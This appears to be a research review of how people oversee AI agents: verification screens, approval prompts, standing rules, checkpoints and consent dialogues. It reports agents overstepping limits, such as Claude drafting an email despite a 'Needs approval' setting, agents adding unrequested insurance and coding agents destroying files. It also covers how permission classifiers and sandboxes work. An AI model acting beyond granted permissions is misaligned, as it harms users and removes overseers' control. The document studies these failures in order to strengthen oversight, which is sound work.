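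The figures favour the specification but don't prove that it works better. They represent 9, 12 and 15 successes out of 23 judgements, and each view had its own tasks, so the specification's may have been easier. The scoring also differed, because "too little information" counted as a right answer for both of the wrong outputs in the citation view, but for only one of the two in each of the other views. The researchers also prepared every view by hand, whereas a product would have to generate them.

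Graphs can still help users check work, despite this result. The workflow graph that Wu and colleagues tested helped people catch errors. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Nguyen (2025) reported that an interactive graph of mathematical reasoning raised error detection from 73.5% with ordinary text to 85.6%. A box in a mathematical solution can contain the calculation that the reader needs to check, whereas a box labelled "Find ticket prices" doesn't contain the prices.

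Time is a more serious problem for the specification. Participants guessed that the tasks would take them an average of 7.1 minutes to do themselves, but checking the agent's work took 8.7 minutes. The comparison is rough, because participants were also thinking aloud and filling in answers, and their estimates were capped at "10+". But if checking takes as long as doing the task, many users will stop checking.

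### Faster checking, the same number of missed errors

The new interface in the third study was meant to combine the specification's strengths with the context people had missed. It put the requirements and assumptions on the same screen as the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had completed it, a yellow question mark if its status was unknown, or a red cross if something contradicted it. Selecting an item scrolled to the relevant text and screenshot and highlighted both.

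Twelve new participants judged four runs with this interface and four with the ordinary trace and screenshots. Half the outputs in each set were wrong. In one run, the agent calculated that annual passes to the Philadelphia Museum of Art would save a group $195, but the correct figure was $265. Participants had about five minutes per run and could use a browser to look things up.

| Measure | Ordinary trace | New interface |
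|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong outputs caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right outputs rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when an error was caught | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when an error was missed, out of 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The counts in the table are calculated from the percentages and averages in the paper. The paper reports differences as Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two averages by the spread of the scores and corrects for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The effect was 0.18 for accuracy, −0.65 for time when people caught an error, and 0.85 for confidence when they missed one. With only 12 participants, the 95% confidence intervals for accuracy and time include zero, and the one for confidence only just excludes it.

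Participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong outputs with either interface, so the small gain in accuracy came from accepting two more of the right ones. With both interfaces, about a third of the outputs they accepted were wrong. The researchers had made half of the outputs wrong, so that share would be lower with a more reliable agent, but catching 54% of the errors is poor for people who knew their job was to check.

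The green ticks may have made participants more confident in their mistakes, as Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers set the ticks by hand from the agent's own trace, so if the agent had wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the interface showed a tick where the user needed a warning. A checklist marked independently of the agent might do better, but the study didn't test one.

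Ticks for passed checks can mislead users even when they are accurate. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026), 36 people used a coding agent to write short Python programs. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect but passed the checks that participants ran before handing it in. Although the instructions had explained that these checks covered only basic functionality, participants fixed the defect in only 28 of 71 such tasks. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

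Partway through, participants saw how their first three programs had actually performed. They then fixed 18 of 35 of these defects, compared with 10 of 36 earlier, but their average confidence on such tasks barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09. Time was a better guide to whether they had found the defect, as they spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they did and 5.8 where they didn't. A product therefore shouldn't treat a user's confidence as evidence of a careful check. It can also make each tick more specific, such as by replacing "Price ✓" with "Total matches the airline's receipt".

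### Evidence the user can handle

Reading about a price is different from seeing it on the page with the same dates and filters that the agent used. Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026), in *HANSEL*, built a system around that idea. HANSEL stands for "Highlighting Agent Navigation Steps as Evidence Links". It works on the record of a finished run in three stages:

1. **It selects the evidence.** A language model receives the request, the agent's answer and the steps grouped by web page. It picks out the pages that the answer depended on and drops failed attempts, abandoned plans and routine navigation.
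2. **It rebuilds each page.** HANSEL opens the live website and repeats the agent's searches, clicks and scrolling, so that the user sees the page with the same filters and position.
3. **It highlights what mattered.** Red marks show the relevant facts and settings, and the user can click or type on the page to test or correct them.

In one example, a user asked for the cheapest student apartment in Detroit, but the agent searched Highland Park. A link to the website's home page wouldn't reveal the mistake. HANSEL's rebuilt page shows the location next to the correct student filter and price order, so the user can change the location and see the right results without starting again.

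The researchers examined 96 recorded runs, which averaged 12.3 steps over 5.2 pages, and judged that only a quarter of the steps mattered for checking the answer. HANSEL found 86% of the pages they had marked as evidence, and 80% of the pages it selected were ones they had marked. A user who sees the selected pages can't easily tell when an evidence page is missing. HANSEL also sometimes presented the agent's reasoning as if it were text on the page.

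Fourteen people then checked eight agent answers each, half with HANSEL and half with a more conventional display of the answer and source links. Both displays included the step-by-step trace. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong. Participants had five minutes to submit the correct answer, so they had to both spot the wrong answers and correct them.

When participants submitted a correct answer, they took an average of 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 without it. They also rated the effort lower, at about 2.9 out of 7 compared with 4.4. Screen recordings show that with the conventional display, much of the time went to moving between the answer or trace and an ordinary browser, often to repeat the agent's search. With HANSEL, participants finished half of their successful checks without leaving the interface.

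Accuracy was 82.1% with HANSEL and 75.0% without it, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. When the answer they were checking was wrong, participants submitted the correct one in 19 of 28 cases (67.9%) with HANSEL and 17 of 28 (60.7%) without it. Their average confidence rose much more clearly, from 4.82 to 6.05 out of 7.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found largely the same pattern. In both studies, people checked faster and felt surer, with no clear improvement in accuracy, though one paper presents its interface as a success and the other warns of false confidence. Both studies used the same two museum-price questions, except that the HANSEL version of one specified that the family lived in Washington State, which removed an assumption the other version left to the agent.

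The results differ most on time. HANSEL's time saving was about the same when the researchers included wrong answers. With the Microsoft interface, the average time across all judgements fell only from 233 to 221 seconds. HANSEL's participants had to supply the correct answer, so a live page with the filters already set saved them a lot of work. The Microsoft participants only had to answer yes or no, and several found the new interface crowded and hard to learn.

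It isn't clear whether HANSEL also makes people surer of their mistakes, because Zhang, Hwang and Nam report confidence for right and wrong answers together. Some of their participants used the evidence as a starting point for their own check. Others mainly checked that the agent had taken the steps they expected and didn't look closely at whether those steps were done correctly, much like the people in the Microsoft studies who trusted a reasonable process.

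### Marking the list without relying on the agent

A product can't simply ask the agent to list its assumptions, because agents differ in how readily they state them. *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on 86 everyday tasks. When information was missing, most GPT and Claude models tended to state their assumptions, while Qwen's and Google's models more often filled the gap without mentioning it. The paper gives the example of a traveller who relies on public transport and books accommodation before discovering that the agent's itinerary assumes a car.

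A separate program can draw up the list and mark it. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes one that derives criteria from the user's request and scores every screenshot for its relevance to each criterion. It then marks the criteria from the screenshots, giving them precedence over the agent's claims, and looks for unrequested actions with material side effects. This last step matters for the Lisbon booking because the request didn't say "no travel insurance", so a list of requirements derived from it wouldn't include that.

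*VeriCUA* (2026) presents another such program, which gives each requirement a status and cites the evidence for it. In one case, the user asked for a single video and the agent recorded three clips. Two other automated judges passed the run, but VeriCUA rejected it after checking the files on the device. In another case, the agent recommended a park even though a map displayed 18 steps before the end showed a closer one. The final answer read well, and two of three judges accepted it.

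These are selected cases, so they don't show how often such programs are right. A false tick from a separate program could mislead a user just as badly as one from the agent. The program should be able to mark a requirement as unknown, and the interface should clearly distinguish this from a requirement that has been met.

### A review screen for the finished booking

These findings suggest the following order for a review screen, with the Lisbon booking as the example.

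1. **State the result in terms the user can check.** "Manchester to Lisbon, direct, out Friday and back Monday, hand luggage only, £211 paid."
2. **Put problems before successes.** Show unmet requirements first, then unknown ones, and fold away those the agent met. Include anything it did beyond the request: "Bought £24 travel insurance, which you didn't ask for."
3. **List the assumptions that could change the result.** Start with the ones that matter most and name the alternative: "Compared fares on one site only. The airline's own site may be cheaper."
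4. **Attach evidence to each claim.** Open the page with the relevant filters set and the fact highlighted. Where the page has since changed, as a payment page will have, use the screenshot from the run, if the product has kept it. If nothing supports a claim, state that plainly.
5. **Keep the full trace one click away.** Open it at the step behind the item the user selected, with the steps before and after it visible.
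6. **Let the user act on what they find.** Offer to cancel the insurance, change an assumption or resume from the faulty step, so that one error doesn't mean repeating the whole task.

Nobody has tested this screen as a whole, and the evidence for its parts is uneven:

| Element | What the user studies tested | What is inference |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested them with marks based on the agent's account | That independent marks, with problems first, would raise the catch rate |
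| Assumptions | The same studies included them, and participants liked them | Ordering them by their effect on the result |
| Evidence for claims | Both teams found faster checking and no clear gain in accuracy | Stating plainly that a claim has no support |
| Full trace | Both teams kept it available, and participants used it | That hiding it until the user asks does no harm |
| Unrequested actions | Neither team tested a separate warning | That a warning would lead users to catch more of them |
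| Repair | Zhang, Hwang and Nam tested correction on live pages | Changing an assumption and resuming the run |

The third Microsoft study also tested its requirements, assumptions, highlights and links together, so its results don't show which of them saved time or which raised confidence. A designer who can build only part of the screen should probably start with the unmet requirements and unrequested actions, because users most need to see these and an agent's closing message may omit them.

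For expensive or irreversible results, the screen could also ask the user to check one fact before accepting, such as the breakdown of the £211. Zhang, Hwang and Nam suggest such prompts to keep people from accepting evidence too readily, but didn't test them. The prompts would need to be rare so that users don't stop paying attention to them.

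## Deciding when to ask for permission

The review screen can offer to cancel the £24 insurance, but it can't call back a passport number that the agent has sent to the wrong company. Some actions need a decision before the agent takes them. The user can make that decision on the spot or ahead of time, or leave it to software. Products and research prototypes use six main arrangements, often in combination. Here is how each would handle the Lisbon booking:

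| Arrangement | In the Lisbon booking | Case for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | About 60 requests | Nothing happens without the user's agreement | People stop reading the requests |
| Approve the plan | One request before the agent starts | The user reads five lines while everything is still open | The plan can't mention the ticked insurance box |
| Approve at checkpoints | Requests after choosing flights and before paying | The user can catch an error before the agent builds on it | Someone has to pick the right points |
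| Sandbox | The agent works in a closed-off browser with no saved card | The limits hold even if nobody is paying attention | The agent can't pay until someone lets it out |
| Model review | A second model passes routine clicks and refers the rest | Few interruptions, and no fatigue on a long run | The model can be wrong, and the user may not know that it decided |
| Standing rules | "Never buy extras", set in advance | One decision covers many runs | A rule may not fit the next case |

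### Constant requests or invisible decisions

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) surveyed 21 proposals for letting individual users set an agent's permissions. In May and June 2026, they also tried five commercial products: Claude's chatbot, Claude Cowork (an agent that works on files on the user's computer), ChatGPT's chat mode, its agent mode, and Codex.

The 21 proposals pursue three main aims. Twelve try to spare users work, for instance by accepting rules in ordinary language or predicting what the user would want. Eleven define their rules with formal precision. Twelve enforce the rules deterministically, so that fixed code or the user makes the decision instead of a language model, whose answers can vary and which a malicious web page can manipulate. None fully achieves all three.

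Only three of the proposals rely on asking the user for permission as actions come up, but four of the five products did so at least some of the time. Researchers are mostly designing replacements for the method that most of these products used.

The products also sometimes failed to ask when they should have. Michael and Roesner set Claude's permission for creating email drafts to "Needs approval", but Claude created a draft without asking, and the browser's log marked the action as requiring no approval. The researchers reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic. Claude explained that it had inferred permission from the request, which is reasonable enough, since someone who asks for a draft presumably wants one. But the user had chosen to be asked, and the only other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked". An unwanted draft is easy to delete, so the bigger problem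 is that a user who sees no request will assume nothing has happened.

Claude Cowork kept its access to a folder in old sessions, and the researchers found no way to revoke it inside the app. Codex was clearer because its automatic review is a visible setting that is off by default, though users can't turn it on for only some tools. The researchers observed these closed products from the outside, and updates may have since fixed particular faults.

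### Why a high approval rate doesn't prove inattention

The usual objection to asking about everything is approval fatigue, and the most quoted figures for it come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. By default, it used to ask before every file write and command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Anthropic put the approval rate at 93% in March 2026, as the technology blog Flowhat (2026) reports, and at 97% that August, in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Anthropic was citing the approval rate in support of its own product, since auto mode replaces most of the requests with a model's review.

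An approval rate can't show by itself whether people are paying attention, because it also depends on how many requests deserve a yes:

approval rate = (1 − b)(1 − f) + b(1 − c)

Here b is the share of requests that are bad, c is the catch rate, and f is the share of good requests that the user refuses by mistake. Suppose 30 of 1,000 requests are bad. A user who judges every request correctly refuses those 30 and approves 97%. A user who ignores the requests and clicks "No" at random 3% of the time also approves 97%, but catches only about one of the 30. Anthropic acknowledges that most of the prompts were probably for safe, routine commands. The rise from 93% to 97% is just as hard to interpret, since it could reflect tired users, a better agent or a different mix of tasks.

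Researchers can tell these apart by planting requests that are known to be bad and counting how many people refuse them. Anthropic did this, according to the software vendor Hyrax. Human testers caught a disguised dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases (13.6%), while auto mode's classifier blocked 937 (89%). The testers blocked roughly 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. That decline is much better evidence of fatigue than any approval rate, provided that the later commands were no harder to spot. However, Anthropic was testing its own product. The commands were also disguised, so people might do better with a plainly worded request such as "Buy £24 travel insurance".

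Hyrax adds that users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, and infers that developers read plans carefully but click through individual prompts. This supports asking users to approve the plan, but less strongly than it seems. Users often reject a plan just to ask for a different approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch a problem.

A sandbox limits what the agent can reach, so the agent can work inside it without asking for the user's attention, and its mistakes can't spread. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance", since each new capability needs configuring. Sandboxing suits programming better than shopping. An agent can edit and test a copy of some code without affecting the original, but it can't book a flight without sending a name and a card number outside the sandbox. A sandbox could cover the fare search, which is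 most of the 60 steps, and leave the user to decide about the few steps that reach beyond it.

### Reviewers who approve more and comment less

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for fatigue among people who review code that AI agents submit to public software projects. They followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten such submissions, covering 11,429 reviews over about seven months.

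Reviewers approved 27.9% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. Splitting each person's reviews into an early and a late period gives a smaller rise, from 30.1% to 36.8%. This is probably the better measure of how much a typical reviewer changed, because it compares people with themselves. Only 52% of reviewers approved more often in the late period, and 28% approved less often.

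Yu and colleagues found that agents' submissions hadn't become shorter, which could have explained the rise in approvals. Reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general either, since approval of human-written code in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June. The average number of comments per review of agents' code dropped from 1.01 to 0.79, and the reviewers whose approval rates rose most tended to cut their comments most. The researchers take this as a sign that reviewers were inspecting the code less.

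That may be right, but reviewers also write less when they have no objections. If the agents' code improved, approvals would rise and comments would fall without anyone becoming careless. The study didn't measure code quality, so it can't rule this out. Reviews also took longer to arrive, with the median rising from 3.9 hours in the early period to 13.5 in the late one, which suggests a growing backlog. The results are consistent with habituation but don't establish it. Reviewing code is also a professional task with colleagues looking on, unlike clicking "Allow" in a travel app.

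### When users write the rules themselves

Standing rules seem to offer an alternative to asking each time, because the user decides once and the agent doesn't have to wait for an answer. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared them with per-action approval and model review.

In August 2026, 113 people in the United States who didn't work in software supervised a simulated assistant through one scripted day of email, a trip to the airport and some tidying up. The assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, including posting publicly that the user was travelling, reading private messages and adding travel insurance, as in the Lisbon booking.

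The first group approved or refused each of the 18 actions. For the second group, a model had already allowed eight actions and left the other ten to the user, including all seven cases of overreach. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions, such as adding the trip to a calendar, belonged to none of these kinds and ran automatically. Everyone saw the same plain description of each action.

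| | Per-action approval | Model review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Approved the $12 insurance when asked | 12 of 34 | 22 of 44 | 19 of 31 |

People with standing rules had the weakest protection, letting through on average about 1.4 more of the seven overreach actions than people who approved every action individually. That difference remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons, but the difference between standing rules and model review did not. Most of the necessary actions went ahead in every group.

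This is partly because participants rarely used the rules to decide in advance whether an action could run. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", 16 to "never" and 10 to "allow". The 35 participants faced 245 overreach actions in total. The "never" rules blocked 31 of these, the "allow" rules let 15 run, and the "ask" rules sent 199 to the user. Users approved 133 of those 199, which made up most of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead.

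Choosing "ask" doesn't explain the whole result, though, because people in the other two groups also decided on these actions one at a time, and they refused more of them. The approval rate for overreach prompts was 67% with standing rules, compared with 40% for per-action approval and 46% for model review. Selection could explain some of that gap, since the "never" rules had already removed actions that people particularly disliked. But if participants had seen those 31 actions and refused every one, the rate would still have been 58%. Yan can't say why people with standing rules approved so many. Perhaps setting rules made them feel that they had already dealt with the danger.

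Both actions involving private information were overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked them without hindering the tasks. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose that rule, and 23 chose "ask". They couldn't have known which actions would come up, so keeping the option open must have seemed prudent. Participants also didn't always stick to their firm opinions. Before the task, they had said what an assistant should do in eight example situations. In 56 cases, someone who had answered "never" to an example later got a prompt about the matching overreach action, and they approved it in 24 of those cases.

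Participants didn't notice the difference in protection. Their ratings of control, effort, uncertainty, understanding and willingness to use the system didn't differ reliably between standing rules and the other two arrangements, so a product team that relied on a satisfaction survey would have found nothing wrong.

Not every approval was a mistake, however, since some people may have welcomed the extra action. Between 84% and 100% of those asked approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which seems unlikely to do much harm. Approval counts don't show whether people misjudged an action, wanted it, or say yes to most things.

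The study has other limits:

- The day was scripted and lasted about two minutes of decisions, with no real money or messages at stake. It doesn't show how people would revise their rules over months.
- Recruitment was random at first, but Yan later added participants to the standing-rules group alone. Among the 94 people from the original random assignment, only 16 had standing rules. The gap from per-action approval was slightly larger there, at 25 points, so the top-up doesn't seem to have created the result.
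- The three arrangements differed in several ways at once. Four broad categories may have pushed people towards "ask", and narrower rules might have done better.
- The model had referred every case of overreach to the user, so the comparison leaves out what happens when a reviewing model misses one. Yan cites a stress test in which automated systems missed some actions that they should have referred.
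- It is a preprint by a single author, and nobody has replicated it.

Standing rules also depend on sorting each action into the right category, which Yan did by hand for the experiment. A real product would have to work out for itself that a tool called something like "submit_order" spends money. In a separate test, Yan had a language model sort tools into categories from their descriptions. With a simulated "never" rule, the system failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have stopped. Sending doubtful cases to the user cut this to 11%, but raised unnecessary interruptions from 4% to 7%.

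Yan suggests that products should show what "ask" will mean, for instance by previewing typical requests before the user chooses. A product could also propose narrower rules. If a user keeps approving messages to the same person, it could offer to allow those and keep asking about new recipients. For the booking, "Never add extras that I didn't request" would have ruled out the £24 extra but still allowed the flight, whereas a rule against all spending would have blocked both.

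### Where to put the checkpoints

Checkpoints are a middle ground between asking the user about every step and asking only at the end. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, treat their placement as a scheduling problem. They first watched eight people use existing agents and found that most followed the same routine of checking whether the result looked right, going back through the steps to diagnose what had gone wrong, telling the agent how to correct it, and waiting for the agent to redo the rest.

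Checking often costs time for confirmation, while checking rarely means more steps to search and redo after an error. If the user has verified everything up to step i, the expected time with the next checkpoint at step j is:

time to confirm + P(no error by j) × time for the rest from j + Σ P(first error at m) × (diagnose + correct + redo + time for the rest from m − 1)

The sum covers every step m between i and j where the first error could occur. The chance of no error is the product of the agent's success rates on those steps, so it shrinks quickly as the gap grows. At 90% per step, an agent gets through three steps without an error 73% of the time, but ten steps only 35% of the time. The program works backwards from the end of the task, finding the best next checkpoint from each possible starting point. In one five-step example, a user who has verified step 1 should check again after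 steps 2, 3 and 5.

To test the schedule, the researchers had 48 people from a university community supervise simulated agents that filled a shopping cart, edited images or played a cooking game. Six of each person's seven trials contained a planted error. With scheduled checkpoints, people took an average of 229 seconds to finish a task correctly, 13.5% less than the 265 seconds they took when they checked only at the end. They spent more time confirming steps but less time diagnosing errors and waiting for the agent to repeat steps. Thirty-nine of the 48 preferred the checkpoints.

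Checkpoints cut the time by about 29% when the agent went wrong early and by about 2% when it went wrong in the middle, but made the task 4.5% slower when the error came late. For the flight, this favours a checkpoint soon after the agent has interpreted the request, since a search for the wrong weekend makes everything after it useless.

The study doesn't show that the calculated schedule is better than a simple one, because participants compared it only with checking at the end. A checkpoint every four steps might have worked as well. Zhou and colleagues compared other schedules only in simulation, where they gave the agents success rates of 87.5% to 93% per step. At those rates, even the eight-step shopping task would go wrong about two times in three. Checkpoints would save less time with a more reliable agent.

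More seriously, the model assumes that users will recognise a wrong result when they look at it. In the researchers' own preliminary study, people missed an existing error in 5 of 40 trials, and participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study missed nearly half of the wrong outputs they checked. A mistakenly approved checkpoint is worse than no checkpoint, because the model then treats all the earlier steps as correct and never sends the user back to them.

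### Predicting what the user would say

If an agent knew what a user would decide, it wouldn't have to ask for permission. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to predict people's decisions about sharing data. They showed 205 people scenarios in which a personal assistant would pass information to a tool, such as a passport number to a travel service. Participants could choose to always share, share this time, refuse this time, or never share.

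The prediction system has two parts. A language model reads the user's earlier decisions, along with details such as age and attitude to privacy. A second program finds people who have made similar decisions and passes on its more confident guesses about what this user would choose, much as a shop recommends products. Together they predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. When the system answered only if highly confident, accuracy rose to 94.4%, but it covered just 25.9% of requests. At that setting, it would decide about 26 of every 100 requests, get one or two of them wrong, and leave the other 74 to the user.

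The prediction system's 85.1% accuracy is less impressive when compared with a program that approves every request, which would have been right 69.3% of the time because participants allowed 5,244 of the 7,563 requests in the evaluation. Without any history of a user's decisions, the system's accuracy was only 66.9%. Its advantage comes from knowing the user's earlier decisions, and even a few help, since decisions from one to four earlier requests raised accuracy to 77.7%.

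Errors were concentrated among particular people and kinds of data. Average accuracy was 97.6% for the easiest fifth of users to predict and 69.7% for the hardest fifth. The system was right 49% of the time for one participant, who happily shared data in some areas of life but not in others. In general, it was least reliable on the data that people most want to protect. It was perfect on hobbies and fitness goals, but got only 59.1% of decisions about payment details right and 71.4% of those about driving licence numbers. For payment details, it mostly erred by refusing what the user would have allowed, so its mistakes would usually cause delay instead of a leak. But it would have shared employment details and travel history in 28.6% of the cases where the user had refused.

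The accuracy figures also cover only the requests on which participants had already made up their minds, answering "always" or "never". Participants gave those answers to fewer than half of the requests on average. For the rest, they wanted the assistant to ask again, much as Yan's participants did.

Even a perfect prediction would only reproduce what the user would have clicked. Wu and colleagues included some requests for data that the task didn't need. When participants mistakenly thought the data was necessary, they shared it about 78% of the time. A system that learned from those decisions would overshare in the same way, but faster. Prediction is better used for low-risk requests, where a wrong guess does little harm, and for suggesting rules for the user to confirm.

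### When a request is worth the interruption

A simple calculation can help to decide whether a particular request is worth making. Ask when:

chance of error × loss from the error × catch rate > time the request takes

Suppose there is a 2% chance that the agent has chosen the wrong dates, and that the user would need 30 minutes to fix the mistake. If users catch 60% of such errors when asked, each request saves an average of 0.02 × 1,800 seconds × 0.6 = 21.6 seconds. People in Yan's per-action group spent 142.1 seconds on 18 decisions, or about 7.9 seconds each, so the request is worth making. If users catch only 20%, it saves 7.2 seconds, which is less than the time it takes to answer. Users must catch more than about 22% of these errors for the request to save time overall.

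A 60% catch rate is close to the per-action group's rate for overreach. At the 13.6% that Hyrax reports for disguised commands, the same request would save only 4.9 seconds. Asking is much more useful when people can recognise the problem, so making a request clearer can be worth more than adding another.

The calculation underestimates the time lost to permission requests in two ways. First, users sometimes refuse things they need, as Yan's per-action group did with about 6% of the necessary actions. If each wrong refusal took two minutes to put right, the average request would take about 7 seconds longer and the break-even catch rate would rise to 41%. Second, 7.9 seconds is how long a request takes someone already at the screen. Someone who has gone to make dinner loses much more time to an interruption, or leaves the agent waiting.

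Requests also affect one another. Suppose a task has ten points where the agent could ask permission, each with the same 2% risk of losing 30 minutes. If the agent asks at three of them and users catch 60% of errors there, asking saves a total of 41 seconds after subtracting the time it takes. If it asks at all ten and fatigue cuts the catch rate to 20%, the user loses 7 seconds overall. The catch rates are invented, but the problem is general. Each of the ten requests looks worthwhile when judged alone at a 60% catch rate, so a team that approves them one at a time can end up with a worse product. Designers should choose the whole set of requests together and estimate the catch rate for that number of requests.

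### Harm that nobody can undo

This calculation works for losses that average out. A user who makes 100 bookings can accept occasionally spending half an hour rearranging one in return for fewer interruptions. But the time saved on the other 99 can't undo a leaked passport number or a permanently deleted file. The chance of such an event is also small and hard to estimate, and the harm may fall on someone who never agreed to the risk, such as a fellow traveller whose passport details the agent was holding.

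The formula also gives the wrong result in these cases, because a low catch rate leads the agent to go ahead without asking. If people can't reliably recognise a dangerous action and the harm would be permanent, that is a reason for stronger protection. Zhou and colleagues call for future work on mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, whatever the agent's estimated accuracy. But a mandatory request stops very little if users approve it without reading, so the product shouldn't rely on it alone.

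Where possible, the product can make an action reversible, for example by moving a file to the bin instead of deleting it, saving a message as a draft, or holding a purchase in the basket. Yan suggests a short countdown for reversible actions, during which the user can cancel. The same delay would help with an email, which the user can stop only before it is sent.

If an action can't be undone, a fixed limit is a safer first defence because it doesn't depend on anyone's attention. For example, the product could send passport details only to airlines it recognises. Michael and Roesner use a similar rule to show why one policy can't suit everybody, since some people want to book through a specialist travel service and others never want to share their passport number. So the product could block unrecognised recipients by default and ask the user about a specific exception, such as this travel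 agent for this trip. The user would then be asked about passport details only in the unusual cases that need a decision.

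## Writing a consent dialogue people can understand

A consent dialogue can appear at the right moment and still give the user too little to base a decision on. Suppose the booking agent stops before sending the passport number to an unrecognised company and shows "Submit form?" with "Allow" and "Deny" buttons. The user clicks "Allow" and the product records consent, but the user couldn't say afterwards who has the number or why.

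### Six facts behind an informed yes

To give informed consent to an agent's action, a person has to grasp six things about it. Here they are for the passport number:

| Fact | In the Lisbon booking | What the user may wrongly assume without it |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Submit the passenger form | The agent is still comparing prices |
| Data | Full name, date of birth and passport number | "Details" means a name and an email address |
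| Recipient | A booking agency, not the airline | The airline will receive the number |
| Effect | The agency stores the number and reserves two flights | Nothing happens until the user pays |
| Whether the user can undo it | The user can cancel the reservation but can't take back the number | Any mistake can wait until later |
| Reach | This booking only, or every later booking too | The permission ends with this form |

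Products often state the action, such as "Click Continue", and leave the user to work out the effect.

A permission's reach can be limited in time, as in "allow for today", or in scope, as in "allow for this airline". A permission with neither limit is a very broad standing rule, whether or not the user realised they were making one.

The dialogue should also include whose data it is, because a request for "your passport number" is quite different from a request for "your daughter's passport number". It can omit other facts when they don't apply, such as the recipient when the agent is deleting a file from the user's own computer.

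### What current requests show

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) reviewed 59 academic papers, 21 production agent systems and 26 security plug-ins. Fifteen of the 21 systems pause for the user's approval while the agent runs. The researchers sorted these requests by how much the user sees when deciding. The last column below is an inference about which of the six facts each form of request can supply.

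| Form of request | Example | Facts it can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Bare question, such as "Allow this action?" | Manus, a general-purpose agent, by default | Almost none |
| Raw command or call | Claude Code by default | The action, and perhaps the data and recipient, if the user can read the command |
| Command with an explanation of the risk | Google's Gemini CLI, when it needs wider access | The action and part of the effect |
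| Before-and-after comparison | Claude Code's file edits | The action, the data and the effect on the file |
| Outline of a plan | Devin, a coding agent | The intended actions, in general terms |
| Summary that opens into detail | GitHub Copilot's agent mode | Potentially all six |

Consent dialogues commonly show the raw command on a single line. Wang and colleagues point out that the most informative dialogues appear for rarer decisions, such as approving a plan or a file edit, while everyday requests to run a command come with the least explanation. They judge that technical users can assess a raw command but non-technical users typically can't. That is very plausible, but they worked from documentation and incident reports and didn't test anyone's comprehension.

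The buttons also often fail to show how much the user is permitting. The most common set of options lets the user allow or refuse an action and have the product remember the choice. Each remembered approval lets the agent do more without asking. The researchers found that only two of the 21 systems let users narrow these permissions again.

Even someone who can read a command may not know what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing people's files. In 31 of them, one cause was an approval request that showed a command but not its effect on the files.

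In one example, a user asked Codex to replace the word "hello" in a single file. Codex requested permission to run a script that checked whether the file existed, edited it, and searched it for the old and new words. The dialogue could have described the effect in one plain sentence, but the user had to work it out from the code. The dialogue also offered to stop asking about `sed -i`, a command for editing files, so a user who wanted one word changed could easily have given permission for much more.

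A short command can still be unclear. `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but it runs whatever code is in `setup.py`. Even an expert who understands the command may not know what they are approving if they haven't read the file.

The 290 cases are reports of things going wrong, mostly from GitHub, where developers report software faults, so the figure of 31 in 290 doesn't estimate how often approval requests are unclear. In 80 of the cases, users had let the agent run without asking for approval, so better wording couldn't have helped them.

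A dialogue should say whether the user can undo an action, because a one-line command looks much the same whether the damage it causes is permanent or easy to repair. In the reported cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell, the damage was at least partly permanent in 40%, took considerable effort to repair in 29%, and was easy to repair in 31%.

The proposed remedy, YoloFS, is a filesystem that lets a command run but holds its changes in a separate area. The user then sees which files the agent added, altered, renamed or deleted before deciding whether to keep the changes. The dialogue can therefore show the command's actual effect on the files instead of a prediction.

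Holding back an agent's changes doesn't protect secrets, because a read can't be undone. YoloFS therefore asks the user before the agent opens certain files, and shows the operation and the file instead of the command. A programmer will recognise its example, "Read ~/.ssh/id_rsa?", as a request for a private key. For most other people, the dialogue would have to explain that this file can give access to other computers.

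The researchers tested YoloFS with agents but didn't measure whether people understood the list of changes. YoloFS covers only files, so it can't hold back an email or a payment.

### What developers say they understand

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and then surveyed 115 others. In the survey, 73.0% said they fully understood how their agents behaved and 24.3% said they partly did, but almost half of the interviewees described partial understanding or none. Several of them said they understood what they could see, such as the agent's output, but not how it chose an action or used their data.

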